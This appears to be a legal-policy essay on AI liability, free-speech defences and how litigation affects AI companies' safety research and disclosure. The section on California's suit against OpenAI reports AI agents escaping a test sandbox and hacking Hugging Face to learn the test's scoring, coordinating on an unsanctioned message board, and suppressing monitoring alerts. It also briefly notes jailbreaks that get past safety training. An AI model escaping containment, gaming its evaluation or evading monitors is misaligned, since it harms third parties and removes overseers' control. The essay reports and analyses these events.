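If chatbot output has the protection that Volokh expects, an ordinary negligence claim over it would be hard to win. *First Amendment Limits on AI Liability* (Volokh, 2024) cites a federal appeals court's decision about an encyclopedia of mushrooms that allegedly contained misleading information about a deadly species. The court rejected negligence and product liability claims against the publisher, partly on First Amendment grounds, but left room for claims of intentional or malicious falsehood. By analogy, Volokh suggests that an AI company might be liable if someone has told it that its model keeps producing a particular dangerous error and it takes no reasonable steps to stop this.

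Negligence liability depends on what a careful company would have found out, whereas liability under Volokh's approach would depend mostly on what the company had been told. A developer that never looked for dangerous errors could therefore be safer in court than one that did. For safety, this is the worst feature of strong free-speech protection. Volokh has not proposed the approach as a way to encourage ignorance, and a system for receiving complaints might reduce the problem.

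On Salib's view, the ordinary rules of negligence would mostly still apply, and a jury could consider whether the developer had tested the model and installed reasonable safeguards. On EPIC's view, First Amendment protection would depend on the claim. A family could sue over a design choice that expresses nothing, but a claim that a chatbot had persuaded someone of a bad idea would face full First Amendment scrutiny.

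### From a damages suit to a safety statute

Garcia sought compensation and changes to one company's app. An appeals court could reject a claim like hers on narrow grounds, by finding that the company owed no duty or that the chatbot did not cause the death. It could also hold that whatever a language model writes is fully protected speech. That holding would apply to every language model, and to statutes as well as damages claims, since the government can penalise speech through either.

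Salib considers a state law that penalises developers whose models explain how to make chemical weapons. Those instructions can be distinguished from a recipe for bubble bath only by their content. If the output is protected speech, a judge would therefore apply strict scrutiny, which requires the state to prove that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Salib thinks a ban covering only the most dangerous answers, such as instructions for the nerve agent VX, might survive.

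He doubts that such a narrow ban would work. Users keep finding prompts that get around a model's safety training, and a model that readily explains how to make tear gas may, with some coaxing, explain how to make VX. An effective law would therefore need a margin of error that counts some less dangerous answers against the developer, but narrow tailoring doesn't allow one. Another test, from *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), lets the government punish speech that is meant to produce imminent lawless action and is likely to do so. It fits AI badly, because nobody intends a model's dangerous answers and a safety law has to act long before the harm is imminent.

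Developers would next challenge testing duties. A law might require them to test a model before release and hold it back if it gives dangerous answers. Whether the model passes depends on what it writes, so the developer could again demand strict scrutiny. It could also argue that the state was making it get permission before speaking, a prior restraint of which courts are especially suspicious. Volokh expects the usual rules on prior restraint to apply to AI output. A law that only required tests, without restricting release, would be easier to defend.

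Disclosure rules fall under a separate doctrine because they compel speech rather than restrict it. In *Zauderer*, the Supreme Court applied lenient review to rules requiring businesses to disclose "purely factual" and uncontroversial information. An ordinary manufacturer is unlikely to avoid that standard. But a developer whose output a court has recognised as its own speech could argue that a disclosure rule would force it to explain its editorial decisions, as a similar rule would a newspaper.

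Each step requires a judge to extend the previous one, and judges often decline to. They can distinguish a romantic chatbot from a weapons manual, and Salib notes that a fair number of laws survive strict scrutiny. The suit would also have to produce the broad holding, which *Garcia* did not. Still, a defendant in a damages suit benefits from the broadest ruling it can get, and the family's lawyers have no duty to protect future statutes.

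### xAI's suits against the states

Elon Musk's company xAI, since renamed SpaceXAI, sued on 29 December 2025, without waiting for a damages case, to block AB 2013, a California law that makes developers of generative AI publish high-level summaries of their training data. The summaries must include the data's general sources, its approximate size and whether it contains copyrighted or personal material. *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj, 2026) calls the law modest. OpenAI and Anthropic posted their summaries without suing.

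xAI argues that the law forces it to speak and takes its trade secrets. It wants the courts to confine *Zauderer* to advertising, or at least to speech that proposes a sale. Sokhansanj points out that this would threaten disclosure rules in finance, the environment and public health as well as in AI. Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law on 4 March 2026, as PPC Land (2026) reports, because xAI had not shown that it was likely to win. The company appealed to the Ninth Circuit and filed an opening brief in May that called his decision "flawed from top to bottom", according to Moreno (2026) in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*. The schedule in CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026) put California's response and the outside briefs in July, and the appeal is the furthest advanced of xAI's speech challenges.

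Even if California wins, the ruling could make other AI transparency laws easier to challenge. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* explains that this depends on which test the judges choose. xAI asks for strict scrutiny, which could endanger nearly any disclosure law, while California wants the lenient review of *Zauderer*. Bernal applied an intermediate test, and xAI's challenge failed even under that. If the Ninth Circuit upheld AB 2013 but endorsed the intermediate test, developers would have a better basis for challenging laws that matter more for safety, such as California's SB 53, Illinois's SB 315 and New York's RAISE Act.

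EPIC and nearly thirty others, including First Amendment scholars and child safety groups, joined a brief on California's side organised by Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. The Knight Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, filed its own brief in support of transparency, summarised in its *xAI v. Bonta* (2026). People can value free speech highly and still think the public should know what went into a model. Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation, another signatory of the joint brief, told Transformer that xAI's chance of winning was probably "pretty low", but that the consequences of a win would be tremendous.

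In April 2026 xAI also sued Colorado over a 2024 law meant to prevent discrimination by AI systems used in decisions such as hiring. Its argument in this case was about the output of its chatbot, Grok. According to Baker Botts (2026), the company said the law would compel it to alter Grok's training, prompts and answers. It accused the state of trying to "embed the state's preferred views into the very fabric of AI systems" (quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Elon Musk’s xAI Sues Colorado Over AI Anti-Discrimination Law*, 2026). xAI was making the same editorial-control argument as Volokh and Barthold, but against a statute.

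The Justice Department intervened on xAI's side. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* reports that a magistrate judge then suspended enforcement at the joint request of xAI, the department and Colorado's attorney general, who expected legislators to change the law. On 14 May Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that dropped the regime for "high-risk" systems but kept transparency and documentation duties. The replacement takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless xAI's pending challenge delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). EPIC thinks the new text may make some or all of xAI's claims moot.

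xAI thus got the old law out of its way without any ruling on speech. The suit may not deserve much of the credit, since a working group convened by the governor had already proposed an amendment in March, before xAI sued. In its third challenge, to Minnesota's ban on software that makes fake nude images of people, xAI again got no ruling on speech. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* (2026) records that a judge refused an injunction in September, mainly because the company had waited almost three months to sue, and that xAI appealed.

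### The Florida State University shooting

The next damages case to test the defence is harder for the plaintiffs than *Garcia*. In April 2025 a gunman killed two people and wounded six at Florida State University in Tallahassee. The accused, a student there, has pleaded not guilty. The widow of one victim has sued OpenAI in federal court, alleging that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack. According to PBS, she alleges that he asked ChatGPT when the student union was busiest. She says OpenAI should have designed ChatGPT to alert someone that the police might need to investigate. A survivor filed another suit in August 2026, according to *Survivor of FSU shooting files lawsuit against Open AI* (Cross, 2026).

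OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the widow's case. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* summarises the company's position that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that in October, with the motion still pending, the widow replied that OpenAI could not use the First Amendment to shield its conduct.

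ChatGPT's answer about the busiest hours at a student union was accurate, and it would be harmless in almost any other conversation. Volokh says it is unresolved whether the Constitution protects truthful information that helps a criminal, but he thinks courts are unlikely to allow claims based on mere negligence. If the widow's case depends on the answer about busy hours, a judge could easily say that ChatGPT was speaking, and might say so in general terms. Her better argument is that OpenAI failed to notice a threat and pass it on. A duty to do so would not change what ChatGPT may say to anybody, although it would raise serious privacy questions.

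The judge can avoid the constitutional question. Courts usually prefer to decide a case on non-constitutional grounds if they can, and OpenAI's arguments about foreseeability and duty would allow that. A dismissal on those grounds would hurt the families and make it harder for others to sue over crimes by users, but it would not affect safety statutes.

### Would fewer suits keep the question out of court?

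Asking injured families not to sue, or to settle early, to avoid a broad speech ruling would probably not keep the issue out of court. Developers would raise the defence whoever sued them, and would go to court themselves if nobody did. Events in 2026 support this. xAI brought three speech challenges to state laws within eight months, and none of them depended on a family's lawsuit. If Salib is right that effective safety laws must regulate output, the first serious one will face the same argument, whatever has happened in the damages suits.

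If plaintiffs held back, developers would also get to choose the cases. xAI picked the laws it challenged, including one in Colorado that the governor wanted to change. A judge who first considers the free-speech question in such a suit hears arguments about compelled opinions and government censorship. In *Garcia*, the judge heard about a child and an app with no age check, and she was unwilling to adopt a broad rule in the company's favour.

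Which suits go first still matters, as does how lawyers write them. A judge can rule for a family over missing age checks without deciding whether a chatbot's output is speech, but a complaint about a few sentences of accurate text invites a broad holding that everything a model produces is speech. Waiting could help, because AI systems increasingly act as well as talk. Kate Ruane of the Center for Democracy & Technology, who thinks users clearly have speech rights in chatbots, told the congressional panel that it was an open question how the First Amendment applies to an AI that buys someone the wrong airline tickets. A court that first took up the defence in a case like that would have less reason to adopt the broad holding. But plaintiffs cannot keep the question out of court until then, because xAI has already taken its own case to the Ninth Circuit.

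## District of Columbia v. Meta and the editing of internal research

Lawsuits can also change what a company is willing to learn and write down, and the clearest record of this comes from social media. In October 2022, many lawsuits accusing Meta and other platforms of harming teenagers' mental health were combined into a single proceeding in a federal court in California. Over the next nine months, Meta researchers wrote to one another that the company's lawyers wanted them to cut or rework studies of teenage users. If lawsuits against AI developers lead to the same advice, they could leave a company knowing less about its model's dangers.

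### The October 2025 order

The District of Columbia sued Meta in its local court in October 2023 under a consumer protection statute. Meta began handing over documents in January 2024. In 2025 the District's lawyers noticed that four of the documents seemed to repeat legal advice and told Meta. Meta demanded them back, citing attorney-client privilege, the rule that keeps confidential legal advice out of evidence. The District asked Judge Yvonne Williams to rule that Meta could not use the privilege.

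Williams read the documents in private and ruled on 23 October 2025, giving her reasons in the Superior Court of the District of Columbia's *Order Granting the District's Opposed Motion for an Order Finding No Privilege*. In two of the documents, dated between November 2022 and July 2023, researchers passed on lawyers' advice to remove parts of their research showing that Meta knew teenagers were developmentally vulnerable. The lawyers feared that government investigators would use those parts. A third document concerned the lawyers' efforts to block or redesign research on harm to teenagers' mental health because of the litigation risk. The fourth contained an account of legal advice about a presentation on teenagers' exposure to harmful content. Williams listed verbs from the advice, including "remove," "block" and "limit."

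The presentation matters most for safety because the researchers had planned to give it to Meta's executives. Cutting a finding from it, unlike cutting one from a published paper, would keep the finding from the people who could fix the problem. Williams did not say what the lawyers wanted changed or whether the executives ever saw the presentation.

Williams rejected two of the District's arguments. Meta's log of withheld documents was inadequate, but both sides accepted that the documents contained legal advice. The District also pointed out that Meta's president of global affairs had publicly denied in 2021 that the company commissioned research and then buried it. She held that Meta had not given up the privilege, because a general denial reveals no specific legal advice.

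Williams found that the crime-fraud exception applied. A client loses attorney-client privilege if it consulted a lawyer to get help with a crime or fraud and then misused the advice. In the District, the exception also covers misconduct "fundamentally inconsistent with the basic premises of the adversary system". Williams thought the advice fitted that description because the lawyers gave it to limit Meta's liability when the company was already facing suits over the same subject. She ordered Meta to produce the documents within a week.

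Williams found only probable cause, which is a low standard. She wrote in a footnote that she had not been asked to decide whether Meta had in fact acted on advice to commit a crime, fraud or misconduct. The evidence was also second-hand, because the documents were the researchers' accounts of what lawyers had told them. In Bloomberg Law's *Meta Loses Bid to Block Internal Docs on Teen Mental Health* (2025), a Meta spokesperson called the discussions routine and said that "no research findings were deleted or destroyed".

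### Other courts and the same documents

On 5 January 2026, Williams refused to reconsider. *Meta Can't Revisit Order Blocking Clawback Of Attorney Docs* (Curley, 2026) reports that she accused Meta of "sleight of hand" in how it now described the messages. Within ten days, two California courts had reviewed the same four documents and reached the opposite result.

*No Crime-Fraud Exception For Meta Docs In Discovery Row* (Field, 2026) reports that the judge supervising discovery in the federal proceeding ruled on 12 January that the exception did not apply. He had more evidence than Williams, who declined to consider Meta's sworn statements, in which employees denied destroying anything. Meta also still had the versions of the research from before and after the advice. A Los Angeles judge in a parallel group of state cases agreed on 15 January. She held that the privilege covers a lawyer's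 advice on the direction of future research, how to describe the findings and whether to publish them, provided the company doesn't destroy the evidence or conceal it in litigation.

Both rulings appear in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief Amici Curiae of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States* (2026), which the Chamber and NetChoice filed when Meta took Williams's order to the District's highest court. The two groups argue that she put ordinary legal advice at risk. Company lawyers routinely tell staff not to write "this is negligence" in their notes and to mark speculation as opinion. One guide the brief cites is titled *Ten Steps to Avoid Creating the Internal Document from Hell*. If such advice might later become evidence, companies may stop asking for it and censor themselves instead.

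The Chamber represents businesses that want the privilege to be as broad as possible, but Williams's reasoning is open to its objection. Almost any advice about legal risk makes a company's liability harder to prove, so a test based on whether the lawyers were obscuring liability has no obvious limit. Williams could instead have distinguished advice that makes a record more accurate, such as telling an engineer not to guess at legal conclusions, from advice that makes it less complete, such as telling a researcher to remove a finding because investigators might use it.

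On 16 July 2026, the D.C. Court of Appeals denied Meta's petition for a writ of mandamus, an extraordinary order that corrects a lower court in the middle of a case. According to MLex's *DC Court of Appeals denies Meta petition to keep documents confidential* (2026), the judges would have granted it only if the record had "clearly and indisputably foreclosed" Williams's conclusion. The court left her order in place without endorsing her reasoning.

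Meanwhile, the federal court allowed access to edited research without breaking the privilege. In May 2026 Magistrate Judge Peter Kang again rejected the crime-fraud argument, this time over a slide deck that Meta's lawyers had wanted altered. But he ordered Meta to produce the original version, as Daily Journal's *Judge rejects bid to pierce Meta privilege claims in social media MDL* (2026) reports. In August the trial judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, went further when Meta tried to stop a former researcher, Jason Sattizahn, from testifying that its lawyers had pushed him to change his findings. Daily Journal's *Meta judge draws line between legal, business advice in privilege fight* (2026) quotes her view that a lawyer's comments on ongoing research are "business advice" and therefore unprotected. She added that even where a message is privileged, the researcher may describe what the report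 contained before the lawyer changed it. She also doubted that Sattizahn's work on virtual reality was relevant to the case.

Editing a study therefore gains a company little if the earlier draft survives, because the plaintiffs can show a jury both versions. But if the company never starts the study, it has no draft to hand over. The Los Angeles ruling protects the advice not to start, although the plaintiffs may still tell the jury that the research changed direction or went unpublished. These decisions discourage companies from altering their research but give them little reason to do more of it.

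### Internal research before the juries

Two verdicts in March 2026 showed that a company's internal research can cost it money in court. On 24 March a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million. The NYU Center for Cybersecurity's *Evidence from CCS Research Center Impacts Landmark Ruling* (2026) and the Harvard Gazette's *Social media firms lost two bellwether cases, but future remains unclear* report that a Los Angeles jury awarded $6 million the next day to a 20-year-old woman who had sued Meta and YouTube. New Mexico's attorney general had accused Meta of unconscionable trade practices over what it told the public about safety. The Los Angeles jury found that the platforms were defectively designed and that the companies had failed to warn users, according to Bloomberg Government's *Meta, Google Cases Rewrite Playbook, Sidestep Free Speech Shield*.

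Brian Boland, a former Facebook executive, testified in both trials. He told Vanian (2026), in *Meta's court losses spell potential trouble for AI research, consumer safety*, that the company's own research seemed to contradict what it said publicly. Such research is damaging because it is evidence of what the company knew, which a jury would otherwise have to infer. New Mexico's investigators also had evidence that didn't depend on Meta's research. They had created a profile of a fictional 13-year-old girl, which child abusers flooded with images and solicitations.

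The suits may not have started Meta's retreat from research. Vanian writes that the company began restricting its research teams after Frances Haugen, a Facebook employee, became a prominent whistleblower in 2021. Fear of another leak could explain much of what followed. The documents in Williams's order are better evidence of harm from lawsuits in particular, since the researchers who wrote them said the lawyers' reason was legal exposure.

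The litigation has also achieved a good deal. In August 2026 a New Mexico court ordered Meta to pay a further $567 million into a fund to reduce the harm to young people. Later that month, less than ten days into a trial brought by four states, Meta settled with 52 attorneys general for up to $17.1 billion. A federal judge approved the deal on 26 August (Mealey's, *Judge Approves $17B Settlement In Meta Social Media Addiction MDL*, 2026). *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) lists the changes Meta must make for teenagers, including limits on late-night access and daily use, an optional feed that isn't personalised, and age checks. EPIC notes that the states' claims relied heavily on Meta's internal research, which the states had obtained through discovery.

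The settlement also pays for new research. Meta will help set up an independent foundation and share consenting users' data with it, according to IAPP's *Meta, US attorneys general reach multibillion-dollar settlement*. An outside auditor will have access to raw data and internal documents, though Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a nonprofit, told Bansal and Hendrix that the states will apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential. According to Mealey's, the deal also resolved the District of Columbia's claims. The District's highest court is therefore unlikely to review Williams's reading of the crime-fraud exception in an ordinary appeal.

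The suits probably helped teenagers on Instagram more than the lawyers' editing harmed them. The settlement includes limits that Meta had not accepted before the trial, though Arturo Béjar, a former Meta child safety leader who testified for the states, says it "addresses but does not solve" serious remaining problems. Users of other products may have more to lose, because company lawyers who followed the trials have seen that research on harm can be used as evidence in court.

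### OpenAI's messages

OpenAI has already had to hand over internal discussions of this kind. On 1 October 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ruled on documents that OpenAI had withheld as privileged from authors and news publishers suing it for copyright infringement in New York. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Produce Slack Messages About IP Risks, Data Deletion* (2025) reports that she rejected the privilege claim for most of them, including emails and Slack messages about how OpenAI trained its models and why it deleted books from a pirate library.

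Some of the messages were about "model safety and training". Favro, in *Lessons from the OpenAI Litigation on Safeguarding Privileged Information*, explains why the privilege didn't cover them all. In some, employees considered whether to ignore legal advice, without saying what the advice was. In others, they asked whether the lawyers had answered a question, without repeating the question. OpenAI had to produce both kinds because neither disclosed any legal advice. Wang let the company withhold passages that recorded its lawyers' concerns. She also went message by message through a Slack channel that OpenAI had set up for legal advice on its general counsel's instructions, and found that several messages there neither sought nor gave any.

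OpenAI also lost its privilege claim over a spreadsheet of prompts and its model's answers. OpenAI said that staff had made the spreadsheet after in-house lawyers told them to work together on copyright compliance, but Wang saw no privilege label and no comments from a lawyer. This may be the most important part of the ruling for safety researchers, because testing whether a chatbot gives dangerous answers often produces the same kind of list, and a lawyer's request for the test won't necessarily make the results confidential.

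Wang's order concerned copyright, but employees who write candidly about safety now have good reason to expect that outsiders will read what they write. Musk's suit against OpenAI has since made more of the company's internal documents public.

Favro, who advises companies on discovery, suggests that they label privileged documents "privileged" and add a sentence explaining why a lawyer was involved. He also warns them not to put that label on ordinary documents. A company that followed only the first half of his advice would route more of its safety work through lawyers.

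### Do AI companies write less down?

There appears to be no public evidence that any AI developer has cut its safety research, or told staff to stop writing about risks, because of a lawsuit. Vanian raises the possibility, but he also reports that OpenAI and Anthropic invested heavily in studying how their products affect users and publishing the results. The National CIO Review's *Meta's Court Losses Put AI Governance Under New Pressure* raises the same concern but gives no example.

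The case for concern is therefore indirect. Lawyers at one large technology company apparently gave this advice, lawyers elsewhere teach staff to be careful about what they write, and AI developers now face the same kind of suits. However, some lawyers, such as Ryan and colleagues, advise AI companies to record their tests. The messages in Wang's order also show that OpenAI's staff were still discussing safety in writing when they sent them, and not very cautiously.

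The lack of direct evidence is hard to interpret, because a memo that was never written can't be found and the advice not to write it is usually privileged. Outsiders know about the advice from Meta's lawyers only because researchers put it in writing and Meta then handed those messages to its opponent. Counting published safety papers before and after a suit wouldn't settle the matter either, since companies also publish less to keep technical secrets from competitors.

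### The 6D effect

Written records can also make a company more careful. *The 6D effect*, a 2023 blog post by the AI researcher Stephen Casper, takes its name from "Duty to Due Diligence from Discoverable Documentation of Dangers". Casper argues that a single email warning of a danger can have great influence, because a plaintiff can obtain it in discovery and show that the company knew. Managers who understand this have a strong reason to deal with the danger before anyone gets hurt. Casper thinks a warning is most powerful when it comes from one of the company's own employees, and he advises people at AI companies to insist on discussing risks in writing.

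He acknowledges that the same rule leads companies to discourage written warnings, and quotes corporate guidance on "safe communication" that aims to prevent incriminating documents. The two effects concern different decisions. The threat of discovery pushes a company to decide in advance that its staff will investigate and write down less. If an employee writes a warning anyway, it changes what the company should do next.

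Casper's examples support only part of his argument. In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Company* (1981), Ford had to pay for a fatal crash after its leadership ignored internal warnings about the Pinto's fuel system. The warnings made Ford liable but did not lead it to prevent the crash. When a warning works, there is no injury and no lawsuit, so cases like this can't show how often warnings succeed.

### An illustrative calculation

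Some invented numbers show how both effects can follow from one rule. Suppose a flaw in a company's product could cause $500 million of harm. The chance of harm is 10 percent if nobody studies the flaw, and 4 percent if the company studies it and fixes what it finds. If harm occurs, the company has to pay 30 percent of the time if it has no records of the danger, and 80 percent if it has them. Its expected liability is the cost of the harm multiplied by the chance that the harm occurs and the chance that the company has to pay.

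| What the company does | Chance of harm | Chance of paying if harm occurs | Expected liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does not study the flaw | 10% | 30% | $15 million |
| Studies and fixes it | 4% | 80% | $16 million |
| Receives a written warning and does nothing | 10% | 80% | $40 million |
| Does not study it, where courts punish failure to test | 10% | 60% | $30 million |

A company that cared only about liability would not do the study. Even if the study and the repair were free, they would raise its expected liability from $15 million to $16 million. They would also cut the expected harm from $50 million to $20 million, so by skipping them the company would avoid $1 million in expected liability and leave other people with $30 million more in expected harm.

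Now suppose an employee sends an unwanted email describing the flaw. The company's expected liability rises to $40 million if it does nothing and $16 million if it repairs the flaw, so the repair saves it $24 million. Without the email, the same repair would have saved only $9 million, by lowering its liability from $15 million to $6 million. This increase in the value of the repair is Casper's effect. The company would still have preferred that nobody write the email, because its expected liability is higher with the email whether or not it repairs the flaw.

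If courts punished companies for failing to test, so that the unstudied flaw led to liability 60 percent of the time, not studying it would cost the company $30 million. The company would then gain from studying the flaw if the study and repair cost less than $14 million. Since they would prevent $30 million of harm, some worthwhile studies would still not happen.

Small changes to the example would make looking the cheaper choice. Looking becomes cheaper if a company without records pays more than 32 percent of the time, or if a record of prompt repair lowers the 80 percent chance of paying to below 75. The second change is plausible, since OpenAI's efforts to reduce false outputs helped it defeat the negligence claim in *Walters*. The temptation not to look is strongest when a study would reveal a danger that the company can only partly fix. If the repair cut the chance of harm to 1 percent,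 looking would be cheaper even under the original rule.

Nobody has measured these probabilities for AI companies. The calculation also leaves out other reasons to study a product, such as keeping customers, satisfying regulators, and many employees' wish to avoid hurting people. It shows that the danger depends on how well a company without records does in court, which judges and legislators can change, but it isn't evidence that any company behaves this way.

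### Rules that make ignorance expensive

Courts already punish the destruction of evidence. Once a company can reasonably expect a lawsuit, it must preserve relevant records. In federal court, if a company destroyed electronic messages to keep them from the other side, a judge can tell jurors to presume that the messages were unfavourable to it. These rules protect existing records but don't require companies to create new ones. If anything, they give companies a reason to avoid writing down anything that could later hurt them in court.

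The crime-fraud exception works in a similar way. As Williams applied it, lawyers who tell researchers to remove a finding risk having a jury read their advice. But the exception has firm limits. In *Kadrey*, the plaintiffs tried to use it to obtain legal advice in a Meta document, alleging that the company had illegally distributed pirated books. Magistrate Judge Thomas Hixson refused in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Discovery Order* (2025) because Meta had created the document after the alleged offence was over. The exception covers only advice that furthers a planned or continuing wrong. Advice to remove findings from a study meets that test far more easily than advice never to commission one, because not commissioning a study is often a lawful business decision.

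Negligence law deals with ignorance more directly, because a defendant is liable for dangers it should have known about as well as those it knew about. The free-speech approach Volokh suggests would remove much of this pressure.

The duty to test strengthens the "should have known" standard. In *Borel v. Fibreboard Paper Products* (1973), an asbestos case, a federal appeals court held manufacturers to the knowledge of experts in their field and required them to test their products, with more research when the danger was greater. Applied to AI, that principle would require the most research from developers of the most capable models. Many courts, however, do not let a plaintiff sue for failure to test alone, and a plaintiff who relies on that failure usually has to show what a proper test would have found.

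It is easier to show what a developer's own testing would have found with a chatbot than with asbestos, where the disease took decades to appear. An expert can ask the model the questions its developer should have asked, much as experts for both sides in *Kadrey* tested whether they could make Llama reproduce books. The developer would have to keep the old version available, because a later model may answer differently. It is much harder for an outsider to reconstruct how a model behaved inside the company before release.

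Legislators can remove some of that difficulty by requiring developers to test their models and keep the results. A developer that skipped a test would then be violating a safety statute, which would help a plaintiff prove negligence. Legislators could also reduce the legal risk of keeping records, for example by barring plaintiffs from using certain incident reports in court, though that would weaken the pressure Casper describes.

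## California's suit against OpenAI and the candid reporting of incidents

AI developers publish a good deal about their models' failures, partly in system cards, which accompany a new model and describe how it behaved in tests. Plaintiffs can quote these reports from the day they sue, whereas they must obtain internal memos through discovery. If plaintiffs can treat candid reports as admissions of fault, developers may publish less, and outsiders will then know less about dangerous models. California's suit against OpenAI is a good place to look for this effect because OpenAI had already published several accounts of the break-in that led to the suit.

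### The break-in and the published accounts

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its experimental models could hack. It ran them as agents, which carry out long tasks with little human direction, in an environment that was supposed to be isolated from the internet. The agents escaped and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to KQED, OpenAI said the agents had reasoned that Hugging Face might be storing the answers to their test. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the intrusion lasted roughly two and a half days and reached five customer datasets. OpenAI learned of it days later from Hugging Face.

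OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July. Two weeks later, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and attorneys general from other states objected in a joint letter that the company had never confirmed its secure environment was secure.

OpenAI then let outsiders investigate. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, sent two staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent a total of six days on OpenAI's premises, according to the text in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI could redact their report, but they wrote that it had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where noted. METR found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. It also concluded that the agents had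 mostly been trying to learn how the test was scored, which differs from OpenAI's first explanation.

In its own report of 26 August, OpenAI acknowledged that the agents had also compromised parts of its research infrastructure. In October the company disclosed that agents it was using internally could suppress monitoring alerts. In November it published research showing that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable.

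### What California relies on

Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, sued OpenAI on 16 November. In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, he accuses the company of unfair competition and of creating a public nuisance, which is an interference with rights that a whole community shares. He asks the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up the profits from them, and to impose a penalty of $2,500 per violation on each of two OpenAI entities.

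Bonta cites OpenAI's warnings to show that it knew of the danger. He notes that OpenAI has warned about AI-powered cyberattacks "for nearly a decade", and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that Bonta also cites the October and November disclosures. Bonta also argues that OpenAI deceived people with its assurances, such as those in the Preparedness Framework, its published policy on dangerous capabilities. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026) reports his allegation that OpenAI never set up the continuous monitoring that the framework called for. His figures for the agents on the message board and in the attack match METR's.

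However, some of Bonta's most serious allegations concern things that OpenAI did not publish. The company told his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua. Bonta accuses it of answering his subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted messages. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) treats this alleged obstruction as the main news. *Vinyas's Shortform* (Vinyas, 2026), a forum post comparing the state suits, notes that California's rests partly on the attorney general's own investigation.

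The published reports therefore made the complaint more detailed, but Bonta probably would have sued without them, because Hugging Face knew about the attack and he had subpoena power. If OpenAI had said nothing, he would have lacked METR's figures but had a stronger claim of concealment.

Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesperson, told Boone that the suit seemed to single out the company over a challenge every major AI lab has identified. He also listed the detailed technical and independent reports OpenAI had published since July. His first point may persuade a judge that OpenAI was no more careless than its rivals, but it also suggests that the whole industry could foresee the danger.

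The penalties for misleading statements could be much larger than those for the incidents themselves. If a judge counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each entity, the total would be only $400,000. But in a 2022 case over Johnson & Johnson's marketing of pelvic mesh implants, a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties, calculated by counting individual misleading communications. Under that method, the penalty for a false assurance grows as a company circulates it more widely. Developers therefore have a reason to make fewer safety promises, but much less reason to hide failures, since an accurate account of a failure isn't misleading.

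It is too early to know whether the suit will make OpenAI publish less. Garrett Baker, a reader who replied to Vinyas, doubted that the suit would move fast enough to have any effect unless the state sought a preliminary injunction, a court order that applies while a case is pending.

### The case for staying silent

Suppose a developer writes in a system card that its model sometimes tries to escape from test environments, and an agent running on that model later escapes and damages a hospital's computers. The hospital's lawyers could quote the card in their complaint as evidence that the harm was foreseeable, which would help them survive a motion to dismiss and get to discovery. If the developer had published nothing, the lawyers might have had to allege its knowledge without any evidence.

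The Irreplaceable Education Fund and other nonprofits sued five developers four days before California sued OpenAI. They also cite a developer's own words, from a long Google DeepMind paper about how to prevent harms from artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at most mental work. In the paper, Google DeepMind acknowledges that such harms could "permanently destroy humanity". A lawyer advising Google could reasonably ask whether the next paper needs a similar sentence.

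A developer gains less from silence than this suggests, though, because foreseeability depends on what a careful company in the field would know. Plaintiffs can use Google DeepMind's paper to help show what SpaceX should have foreseen, and they can use Anthropic's system cards against OpenAI. Lawyers would have to silence the whole industry, or the most candid companies in it, to make the danger look unforeseeable.

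Published tests can also help the defence. In February 2026 a watchdog group alleged that OpenAI had released its GPT-5.3-Codex model without safeguards that its own published framework required. According to Fortune (2026), a spokesperson replied that the safeguards applied only to models capable of long-range autonomy, and cited the published system card as evidence that the model had shown none. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, rejected OpenAI's interpretation. The company also conceded that it had no definitive way to measure that kind of autonomy, but the card allowed it to cite public evidence instead of offering only a private assurance.

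### Evidence from shareholder suits

Nobody has measured how litigation affects what AI developers disclose. Accounting researchers have studied a similar question for decades, because American investors often sue a company after its share price falls, claiming that managers misled them. Managers don't have to publish earnings forecasts, so how often they do indicates how willing they are to disclose information.

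*Shareholder Litigation and Changes in Disclosure Behavior* (Rogers and Van Buskirk, 2009) compared what companies told investors before and after 827 class actions over disclosure between 1996 and 2005. It found that companies provided less information after being sued, and found no evidence that the suits improved disclosure. This is the closest analogue to the worry about OpenAI. However, companies tend to be sued after bad news, and a struggling company may stop forecasting because its future has become harder to predict rather than because of the suit.

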